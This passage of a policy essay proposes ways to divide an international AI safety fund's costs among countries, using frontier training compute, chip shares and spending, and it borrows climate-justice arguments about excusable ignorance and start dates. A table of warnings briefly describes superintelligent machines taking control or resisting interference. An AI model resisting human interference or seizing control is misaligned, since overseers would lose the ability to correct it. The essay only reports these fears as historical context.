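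Negotiators should deduct a country's spending on safety research that the fund would otherwise have bought from the country's bill, and leave its responsibility unchanged. In the earlier illustration, the leading country had 30 percent of capacity and 75 percent of frontier compute, so it would pay 52.5 percent of a $20 billion bill, or $10.5 billion. If it spent $1 billion on such research, it would pay the remaining $9.5 billion in cash, and no other country would owe more. If negotiators instead halved its counted compute, its share of responsibility would fall to 60 percent and its share of the bill to 45 percent. Other countries would have to pay an extra $1.5 billion, even if the research achieved little.

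Weil describes safety research as a public good that companies have too little reason to pay for. This supports giving credit for published work that outside experts have checked, but not for private work that mainly makes a company's own product easier to sell.

A country that trains fewer frontier models already has a smaller contribution to AI risk, so the index does not need to credit restraint separately. Extra credit for models a country decided not to build would again give countries a reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

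### Competition as an excuse

A developer might argue that it had to keep going because otherwise a rival would have taken its place. In a Carnegie Council discussion, the philosopher Garrett Cullity offers a test case in which two people on a beach see two swimmers drowning, and one walks away. The other cannot save one swimmer and then let the second drown on the grounds that he has done his fair share. Christian Barry adds that the rescuer may have a complaint against the person who left, but still has a duty to help.

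The comparison is imperfect because the rescuer can save the second swimmer by himself, while a company that stops alone might only delay the danger until a rival catches up. Competition can therefore weaken the duty to stop alone. It weakens the duty to pay for inspections and safety research much less, because a company can do that without giving up its lead. Once an agreement binds all the rivals, competition no longer excuses what they do afterwards.

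A company that raced because others were racing deserves less blame for its past training runs than one that took the same risks with no rival, but it contributed just as much to the danger. If rivalry cancelled responsibility, the United States and China could each cite the other's actions and owe nothing for the race, and countries that had taken no part in it would bear more of the burden.

Racing can also create risks that no court could assign to a single company. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by moving faster and less cautiously until one of its systems causes harm. He thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable. The index could still count Meta's model in the American total, because it divides the cost of reducing a shared risk without requiring proof that a particular model caused a disaster.

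## Measuring responsibility by past frontier compute

The AI index can measure each country's past contribution to the risk by its frontier training compute. On the best public list of large models, which ends in mid-2025, American developers account for about 90 percent of the training compute and Chinese developers for about 7 percent. Counting chips instead gives the United States 72 to 75 percent and China 10 to 15 percent. Training compute is the better measure because most AI chips are used for work that has little to do with frontier models.

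### From a list of models to national shares

The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI development. Turning it into national shares takes four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off and list the models above it. Epoch set the cut-off at 10²⁵ FLOP, searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, and found 33 models.
2. Estimate each model's training compute. Epoch works from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where a developer discloses too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores. It gives figures for 25 of the 33.
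3. Assign each model to a country. The calculation below uses the developer's home country and treats Google DeepMind as American.
4. Add up each country's compute from a start date. The earliest model on the list is GPT-4, from March 2023.

The shares in this table are new arithmetic from those estimates, not figures that Epoch publishes.

| Country | Models listed | Models with an estimate | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Share |
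|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 18 | 111.5 | 89.8% |
| China | 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 6.8% |
| France | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9% |

China's total consists of GLM-4-Plus (3.6), Doubao-pro (2.5), GLM-4 (1.2) and Pangu Ultra (1.1). The American total consists of Grok-3 (46), Claude Opus 4 (15), GPT-4.5 (6.4), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0) and 12 other models that together add 28.9. Behemoth was still in training when Epoch compiled the list.

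In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg does a similar sum for each year using Epoch's wider database of notable models. He also finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the training compute.

Grok-3 makes up 37 percent of the world total because training runs have grown so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If a country's yearly total grew at that rate, the latest year would supply 80 percent of its cumulative compute and the latest two years 96 percent, so moving the start date further back would change its measured responsibility little.

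The cut-off determines which countries are counted. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is excluded, while the American model Inflection-2, at 10²⁵, counts in full. Raising the cut-off to 5 × 10²⁵ would leave six models, all American, and reduce China's share to zero. Lowering it would probably help the United States, since Epoch AI had counted about 320 American and 169 Chinese models above 10²³ FLOP by September 2025, a ratio of less than two to one.

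A fixed cut-off also goes out of date. Epoch AI's second definition counts a model as frontier if it is among the five largest by training compute when it is released. This fits frontier compute better, but a model ranked sixth would add nothing to its developer's responsibility. Negotiators could avoid this by counting every training run at least a tenth as large as the largest so far.

### How much one missing model matters

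The eight models without estimates, which include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all come from OpenAI or Google, so leaving them out understates the American share. If each had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that share would be 92 percent.

The gap is much larger for newer models. Epoch AI has no training compute figure for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in its table of capability scores, and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The largest training run it has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One more year of fivefold growth would produce a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of all 25 models in the calculation combined. The next table adds one missing model to the original list.

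| Size of missing model | US / China share if it is American | US / China share if it is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 93% / 5% | 64% / 34% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 97% / 2% | 30% / 69% |

A secret Chinese run of the larger size is unlikely. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But a treaty could not use a measure that one undisclosed model can change so much. Even in the American case, China's share falls by two thirds although Chinese companies did nothing differently.

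Epoch also lists 22 models that it thinks fell below the cut-off, though it cannot rule out that they reached it. If all 22 were Chinese and each had used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, China's share would be 21 percent.

Existing estimates can be badly wrong too. When Epoch AI inferred the compute of models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, it inferred 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Because the method gives higher compute estimates for models with better scores, it overestimates the compute used by efficient developers. Developers would correct overestimates and keep quiet about underestimates. An agreement could discourage this by assigning any developer that withheld its records the highest plausible estimate.

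### Counting chips instead

Installed computing power is less affected by this secrecy because large data centres are hard to hide and chip sales leave records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75 percent of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI dates those shares to May 2025.

The newest figures are based on customs records of chip shipments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in October 2026, reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives yearly shares from the same research. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

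| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, to mid-2025 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Number of those models | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Installed AI supercomputers, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Computing power of new chips, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

If responsibility makes up half of the index, using 72 percent instead of 90 percent for American responsibility lowers the American share of the bill by 9 percentage points, or $1.8 billion of the illustrative $20 billion a year. China would pay $0.8 billion more a year if its responsibility were 15 percent instead of 7 percent.

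China's chip total is particularly uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power, but that the ratings may not reflect real performance.

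ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds foreign cloud services to the chips inside China and concludes that the country can use about an eighth of the world's compute. A second ChinaTalk estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate's 2.7 million. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because the second depends on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent 1.9 million.

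The deeper problem with counting chips is that many of them are used for work unrelated to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta owned about 10 percent of the world total, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that it used around half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. That would be about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or half of China's share of new chips since 2022. A charge on installed chips would treat this work as if it contributed to catastrophic risk.

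Chip shares may become a better guide to frontier work if leading AI companies come to hold more of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs. OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If two leading companies had 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

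### Training, experiments and use

Counting only the final training run of each released model leaves out most of the compute used in development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The rest of the spending goes to experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. This compute contributes to risk because developers use the results to build stronger systems.

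A rule that ignores experiments would favour developers that can afford many of them, and so probably the United States. It would also reward a company for keeping its most capable model private, because an unreleased model would not appear on the list. The AI index should therefore include experiments once inspectors can obtain the records.

Counting the compute that runs models for ordinary use would make the total much larger and less relevant. ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes about 431,000 H100-equivalents to run existing Chinese models and 128,000 to train new ones. If use counted, a popular chatbot would increase its country's responsibility every day, even if its developer never trained a more dangerous model. Compute that a laboratory uses to run AI systems as researchers should still count, because its purpose is to produce the next model.

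Developers often build several models on one expensive training run, so that run could be counted twice. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the full compute totals for o1 and GPT-4o would both include the same original run. The copy of Epoch's database on DataHub has separate fields for the base model, fine-tuning, later training and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Negotiators could use the same division, counting the base run once and each later stage when it happens.

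### Which country a training run belongs to

A run can involve a developer in one country, a data centre in another and chips owned by a company in a third. When all three are in the same country, the choice of which one to hold responsible doesn't affect national shares. For example, Epoch AI recorded a plan for Oracle to lease a cluster in Abilene, Texas, to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The United States would be responsible whichever company the rule named.

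Across borders, the rule can move an entire run:

| Rule | Whom it favours | Who would owe more |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the developer | Countries that host or own chips for foreign developers | The United States and China |
| Country that hosts the data centre | Developers that train abroad | Hosts such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia |
| Country of the chips' owner | Developers that rent from foreign companies | The United States, where the largest cloud companies have their headquarters |

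A host-country rule would add anything OpenAI trained at Stargate UAE to the Emirates' responsibility and leave the American total unchanged, although OpenAI is an American company. Epoch's cluster database lists Stargate UAE as a planned one-gigawatt centre in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as its user. The rule would also assign responsibility to few countries. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* reports an Oxford University count of 33 countries with AI data centres, 24 of which have the kind needed to train advanced models.

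Chinese developers could benefit from the same rule. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that developers can use AI chips remotely, by connecting to a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. Epoch AI explains that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, subject to some screening. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the Chinese company Moonshot has been accused of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If such a training run took place in Thailand, a host-country rule would make Thailand responsible for it.

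An owner-country rule also fails, because it would make the United States responsible for whatever foreign customers trained on American companies' machines. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

The developer's country, which can regulate the company, remains the best choice. Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, so inspectors could use cloud bills to trace a run to its developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset that already estimates how much compute each developer uses.

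Some developers could plausibly be assigned to more than one country. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, although DeepMind belongs to an American company. Moving the two Gemini models in the calculation to Britain would lower the American share from 90 to 84 percent and give Britain 5 percent, not far behind China. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns systems by the location of the authors' main organisation, which is simple but does not settle a case like DeepMind's. A responsibility index should use the parent company's country, because the parent controls the budget and receives the profits.

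Poleg divides a joint model's compute equally among the countries involved. This prevents double counting but can assign too much responsibility to a minor partner. Suppose an American company and a British university jointly train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company supplies nearly all the chips. An equal split would give Britain 3.7 percent of the world total, including the new run, which is more than France would have for two Mistral models. Dividing the compute according to who paid for it would be fairer.

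### What compute misses

Training compute is a reasonable starting point because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Epoch can infer compute from benchmark scores only because the two rise together. But compute becomes a weaker predictor of capability over time, and how dangerous a capable model is depends on what developers do with it.

GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer could match it two years later with 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the cut-off. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher rate of 60-fold a year. At that rate, the same model would need only 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP after two years, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval. One participant in the post's discussion thinks 60-fold is too high but threefold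 is too low.

Counting raw FLOP therefore favours latecomers. Negotiators could correct for this by giving later computation more weight. With threefold annual progress, one operation in 2025 would count as nine in 2023; at the 60-fold rate, it would count as 3,600. No one has established which rate is right. The correction would also add weight to the latest American runs, which are already the largest.

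Distillation weakens the link further. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and so gets part of the benefit of the original training without repeating it. Heffernan cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put the United States about 13 months ahead of China. The institute thinks the real lead is about six and a half months, because distillation closes roughly half of the gap. If so, a compute measure that gives China a small share of responsibility would understate how close its models are to American ones.

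Counting part of the original American training run toward China's responsibility would be hard to justify, particularly since the share would depend on how much a model had learned from each source. The measure could include the computation used to generate the answers, but that is usually tiny compared with the original training run.

The training compute estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o are identical, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only OpenAI can still withdraw its model, because Meta published Llama's weights. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found that developers had published the weights of almost half of the large models in an early version of its dataset, mostly the smaller ones. In 2026, the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

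A multiplier for models with published weights would address this, but it would raise China's share, because Chinese companies rely heavily on open models. It would also penalise the models that poorer countries can most easily adapt. Negotiators would do better to apply it only to models that outside testers had found dangerous.

Compute also doesn't measure how carefully a developer tests its models, and nobody has a measure of care precise enough to multiply by FLOP. It can miss dangerous specialised models too. Epoch searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so a smaller model that helped someone design a pathogen would add nothing to its developer's measured responsibility.

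### Capability and spending as substitutes

The first substitute is a count of models that reach a set level of capability. This count would include distilled and efficiently trained models. Outside testers could also check a released model without knowing how much computation its developer used, which is an advantage while companies keep their training figures secret.

The result depends heavily on the level a model must reach to count. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. If only models that set a new record counted, the United States would bear all the responsibility. If the level stayed fixed for a year after an American model first reached it, several Chinese models would probably count too, each as much as the American one.

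The choice of test matters just as much. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the best American and Chinese models were only about 2.7 percent apart on a ranking of users' preferences, but a joint American and British assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Even a broad index can hide such differences. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the top overall score but does not lead on software engineering. For catastrophic risk, the test should measure dangerous abilities directly. Companies could still lower their count by combining several products into one release or by keeping a model private.

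A measure based on development spending would include the experiments and private models that a capability count misses. It would also include salaries and data, and accountants already know how to audit it. But prices differ between countries. A Chinese company that paid a premium for smuggled chips would appear to have done more frontier work than an American company that bought the same chips at list price, while lower Chinese salaries would have the opposite effect. The measure would have to exclude spending on safety research, or a laboratory would increase its country's responsibility by hiring more safety testers.

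Broad investment figures are a poor substitute for records of frontier development. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's main technology companies. Much of that money goes to chips for ordinary cloud customers and other work outside frontier development.

Spending is more useful for estimating the compute of a missing model. For example, if a company spent $100 million on a training run and rented H100s at $2 an hour, it got 50 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the company used 40 percent of that speed, the run took about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The price and the 40 percent are assumptions. At $4 an hour, the estimate would be half as large.

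Before inspections begin, audited development spending is the best basis for dividing the bill, because it covers closed models whose training compute no outsider can estimate. Once inspectors can read chip logs, training and experimental compute should replace it, since compute does not vary with rents and wages. A capability count is too sensitive to the chosen capability level to divide the bill, but it is better than the other two measures for identifying developers that have reached a dangerous level with little spending or compute. Inspectors could use it to decide whose accounts and logs to examine, regardless of the size of their training runs.

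## Excusable ignorance and the start date

Any measure of past responsibility needs a start date. The climate index starts in 1990 because most people who emitted earlier did not know what harm they were causing. By the same reasoning, governments probably lost the excuse of ignorance about AI on 1 November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. But frontier compute has grown so fast that the choice of date hardly changes any country's share of the total.

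### Why the climate index starts in 1990

Baer and colleagues chose 1990 because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report that year and made the risks "widely and publicly evident". They had doubts about the date from the beginning. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius identified the danger in 1896, some universities taught it in the 1940s, and the Johnson administration recognised it in studies in the 1960s. They admitted that an earlier year was defensible, and that it would lower developing countries' responsibility relative to industrialised countries'.

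In their account, ignorance gradually stopped being an excuse. At first, governments did nothing because they didn't know about the problem. As warnings accumulated, doing nothing became a decision to keep the profits and put off the cost, which the 2007 edition calls "active inaction". Some companies may have reached that point before governments did. The Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Defense of Ignorance* mentions evidence that Humble Oil, now ExxonMobil, knew of the problem before 1990.

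The philosopher Axel Gosseries has considered start dates from 1840 to 1995, but most theorists settle on about 1990, according to lecture slides from the University of Colorado. Zahar, in *“Historical Responsibility” for Climate Change in Historical Perspective*, also finds that date a plausible start for states' legal responsibility.

### Whether ignorance excuses

The start date rests on the principle that people should not have to pay for consequences of their actions that they were excusably ignorant of. *Historical Emissions* (Butt 2016) takes this formulation from *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance* (Bell 2011).

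Under strict liability, ignorance is no excuse, because people must pay for the damage they cause whether or not they could have foreseen it. Legal Planet's *Fair Compensation for Climate Damage* (2018) notes that responsibility for carbon would then go back to the start of the industrial age. Shue relies on strict liability when he distinguishes punishing people from making them pay.

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, imagines someone who injures people on the other side of the world by treading on a patch of ground. Nobody could have expected the walker to know this would happen, so it seems unfair to make him pay. Caney had already asked in 2005 why it is acceptable to impose a financial burden on an ignorant person if it is wrong to punish him. He thought Shue's rule considered only the victims and ignored the person who had to pay.

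If the walker profits from his step, however, Caney would make him pay, but no more than he gained. If he gained $1,000 and caused $50,000 of damage, he would owe $1,000. Rich countries would still have large climate debts under this limit, because they gained so much from burning fossil fuels.

Gosseries defended an argument from benefit in 2004 but rejected it in a 2023 book. *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (Duus-Otterstrom, 2024) sets out his reasons for rejecting it. Gosseries argues that emissions before 1990 were not wrongful, because the emitters had an excuse. He also argues that people who inherit the gains from an old wrong are merely lucky, like people born in a country with plentiful natural resources, so they owe no more than anyone equally fortunate.

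Duus-Otterstrom answers with an example. Andrew wants to help Clare's café, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's rival café has rats. Clare gains Betty's customers without knowing why. Dave's café gains just as many because lightning has made a tree outside it unusually beautiful. If Betty needs help, Clare seems to have a reason to give up her gains that Dave doesn't have. Duus-Otterstrom adds that an act can be wrong even if the person who did it was blameless, so benefits may still come from a wrong done in ignorance.

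Butt accepts for the sake of argument that early emitters were ignorant, but argues that this makes no difference if they would have carried on anyway. He suggests a high standard of proof for showing that they would have, such as the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Caney finds the factual claim hard to dispute, since emissions kept rising after people learned of their effects. But he objects to treating people as guilty of a wrong they never had a chance to avoid.

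These arguments apply less to AI developers than to early emitters. The people who burned coal in the nineteenth century are dead, so any burden for their emissions would fall on their descendants. Caney thinks this is unfair because the descendants had no part in those choices. But nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model is still alive, and so are the officials who could have regulated them.

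### What the excuse requires

Someone who pleads ignorance has to explain what evidence existed, who had it, and whether it would have been reasonable to act on it.

The University of Colorado slides break down the evidence into three facts that a past emitter might not have known: that the climate was changing, that greenhouse gases were the cause, and that the change would hurt people. An AI developer might similarly not have known that machines could become extremely capable, that its own methods led to such machines, or that people might fail to control them. Ignorance of any one of these facts could be enough to excuse the emitter or developer.

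Governments generally have better access to evidence than individuals. Wündisch (2017) argues in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990* that individual emitters, even highly educated ones, may be able to plead ignorance after 1990, but governments cannot. The AI index bills governments, so what officials knew matters more than what the average chatbot user knew.

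What counts as a reasonable response depends on its cost. Legal Planet would hold companies responsible at least for emissions they could reasonably have avoided once the risk was clear. A warning too weak to justify closing a laboratory could still justify paying for safety tests, and under the AI index, governments are asked only for that kind of funding.

### Candidate dates for AI

| Date | Document | Who was behind it | Content |
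|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture | Alan Turing | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control at some stage |
| 1965 | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | I. J. Good | Such a machine could design better machines in an "intelligence explosion", and people would need it to be docile |
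| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | A machine far smarter than people might seek resources and resist interference whatever its goal, with extinction a possible result |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, from the Center for AI Safety | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
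| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not |
| 29 January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by 30 countries and by international bodies | A review of the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider social risks |

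Turing and Good were right to raise the question, but neither had a machine to test. A government in the 1960s could have done little with their arguments, because no one knew how to build the machines they described. Arrhenius's warning was stronger evidence in its day, because he had calculated the effect of a gas that factories were already releasing.

It is harder to say whether Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, ended excusable ignorance. The book was a bestseller, and many people in the AI industry read it, but it relied mainly on argument rather than on experiments with systems like the ones he feared. A developer who found the argument plausible had good reason to pay for safety research, which was cheap. But a government that did nothing in 2014 could reasonably say that it was waiting for better evidence.

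In May 2023, people who had built the systems in question signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. The statement presented no evidence, but its signatories were the people best placed to have it. Their companies could not plead ignorance after that, but governments had not signed.

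The states that signed the Bletchley Declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and recognised that developers might fail to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. The signatories included India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as the leading AI powers. Most of the world's states did not sign, but those that trained frontier models did. The signatories did not accept liability for past training or agree how to share costs.

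The climate precedent offers a fair argument for January 2025, when the International AI Safety Report was published. Its contributors reviewed the scientific evidence, so it resembles the climate panel's first report more than a diplomatic declaration does. But Bletchley is the better start date for states, because governments there had already agreed to support this assessment and cannot claim they had never heard of a danger they asked experts to investigate.

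Responsibility could also be phased in. Caney doubts that someone who had reason to think emissions might be harmful should bear as much of the burden as someone who knew, but he finds no obvious answer to how much less. Negotiators could count compute from the period between Bletchley and January 2025 at half its actual amount, though the fraction would be arbitrary.

### Developers who gave the warning themselves

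In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI that December. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and all three companies later trained larger models.

If these developers argue that a careful company should lead because a careless one would otherwise take its place, they are justifying taking a known risk, and so concede that they were not ignorant.

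Their later conduct also supports Butt's argument about people who would have carried on anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before Altman signed. Since signing did not stop the company from training more powerful models, it is hard to believe that an earlier warning would have made it give up GPT-4. Caney's objection still has some force, because a company that did not have to choose at the time might have chosen differently. But OpenAI had a chance to choose soon afterwards, which nineteenth-century factory owners did not.

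The start date should depend on when evidence became public rather than on each company's own statements. If signing a warning started the count, a developer with the same information could postpone its responsibility by refusing to sign.

Evidence that only a developer has needs a separate rule. A laboratory might discover dangerous behaviour in its own tests months before its government hears about it, just as an oil company might have known more about the climate than the public did. If the government recovers its payment through a levy on developers, it could count that laboratory's compute from the day of the discovery, while the treaty would still use one start date for every state.

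### Sincere disagreement

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and publicly dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. The 2025 report recorded agreement among its contributors that general-purpose AI at the time could not escape human control. It also recorded wide disagreement about the following years, as some experts considered a loss of control implausible and others considered it likely.

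LeCun had examined the arguments and rejected them, so he was not ignorant of them. Whether his view excused Meta from taking precautions depends on how low he could reasonably put the probability of catastrophe and how much the precautions would have cost. Suppose the precautions cost the illustrative $20 billion a year and would remove all risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. They would be worth the money if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.2 percent a year. A sceptic who put the chance at 0.01 percent could reasonably refuse, but one who put it at 1 percent could not, even though he thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

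Disagreement is a better excuse for AI developers than for emitters today, because some of the sceptics about AI's dangers are leading experts. Butt points out that many people still deny industry's effect on the climate despite a mass of scientific evidence, and nobody would move the start date forward for them.

Scientists' past doubts about the danger matter more for assigning fault than for dividing an agreed bill. Once governments decide that inspections and safety research are worth paying for, they have in practice settled how seriously to take the risk. If a state could claim a discount because its scientists once doubted the danger, most states would find such scientists and claim it.

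### How little the date changes the total

Suppose that the world's use of frontier compute grows *k*-fold each year, and that negotiators ignore everything older than *n* years. The excluded share can be worked out in three steps:

1. If the latest year's use is 1, the year before used 1/*k*, the one before that 1/*k*², and so on. The total is 1 + 1/*k* + 1/*k*² + …, which equals *k*/(*k* − 1).
2. Everything older than *n* years follows the same pattern, but starts at *k*^(−*n*) instead of 1. It adds up to *k*^(−*n*) × *k*/(*k* − 1).
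3. Dividing the older part by the total leaves *k*^(−*n*).

At fivefold annual growth, about the recent rate for frontier language models, compute older than three years is 5^(−3) of the total, or 0.8 percent. The next table applies the formula to the candidate dates as of October 2026. The last column uses 2.5-fold growth, close to the recent rate for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Both columns assume steady growth since each date.

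| Start date | Excluded at fivefold growth | Excluded at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, July 2014 | almost nothing | 0.001% |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | 6.6% | 21% |

The effect on national shares is even smaller. If American developers did all the frontier training before Bletchley and 90 percent of it afterwards, counting the earlier work would raise the American share from 90 to 90.09 percent. If responsibility makes up half of the index, the United States would owe $9 million more on a $20 billion bill. Starting the count in January 2025 instead of counting everything would save the United States only about $66 million, even if American developers had done all the frontier training up to that month and 90 percent of it afterwards.

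Epoch's list of large models gives a similar result. GPT-4 is the only model on the list that certainly predates the Bletchley summit, and removing it lowers the American share from 89.8 to 89.6 percent. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra five weeks after the summit, so it had probably done most of the training beforehand. Removing that model as well lowers the share to 89.2 percent.

Emissions grew far more slowly. By Caney's figures, yearly global carbon emissions grew fivefold from 1950 to 2006, and people had released about 329 billion tons of carbon since 1751. If emissions rose in a straight line from 5.3 billion tons in 1980 to 8.2 billion in 2006, about 125 billion of those 329 billion tons were released in 1990 or later, and the other 62 percent before 1990. If emissions were 9.5 billion tons a year from 2007 to 2025, those from before 1990 still make up about 40 percent of the total.

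Rich countries also had a larger share of the earlier emissions. Meyer and Sanklecha report in *Climate Justice and Historical Emissions* that industrialised countries emitted more than three times as much as developing ones between 1850 and 2002, or over 75 percent of the total. Caney cites data that put their share at 59 percent in 2004. The climate start date therefore excludes a lot of carbon emitted when countries' shares were very different.

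Duus-Otterstrom calls ignorance an "extremely fleeting" basis for excluding past emissions, because the excluded emissions make up a smaller share of the total every year. That share shrinks over generations for carbon, but if compute grows fivefold a year, the excluded share of compute falls by four fifths in a single year.

### When the date still matters

A very recent start date would change countries' shares of responsibility. If compute grows fivefold a year, a start date six months ago excludes 45 percent of all compute used so far. Counting from the day the agreement takes effect would make every country's past contribution zero. If the agreement then banned frontier training, no one could legally add to the total, and responsibility could not be divided. The agreement therefore has to count some compute from before it takes effect.

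Counting models instead of compute gives old work more weight. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, between the extinction statement in May and the Bletchley summit in November. Its largest version used roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute on Epoch's list. But if countries paid a fixed amount for each published model still in circulation, Llama 2 would count as much as a model a thousand times its size. A start date in May instead of November would then add it to the American total.

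Counting research toward a country's responsibility would raise the same problem. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. A start date in 2023 would excuse the United States from responsibility for the transformer, regardless of how heavily later developers relied on it.

Fault depends most directly on the start date. A surcharge for recklessness would be unfair for a training run done before the developer or its government had good evidence of the danger, but reasonable for an identical run afterwards. Inspectors would have to know when the run took place and what the people in charge knew. If a run continued past the start date, they could count the chip-hours before and after it separately.

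Countries might also owe something other than money. García-Portela (2020) argues that historical polluters should bear some burden for their emissions and that the question is what kind. She proposes symbolic reparation. For AI, that could mean publicly acknowledging early risks or opening old safety records to inspectors. A government could reasonably do this even for models it would not have to pay for.

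## Estimated shares for the United States, China and poorer states

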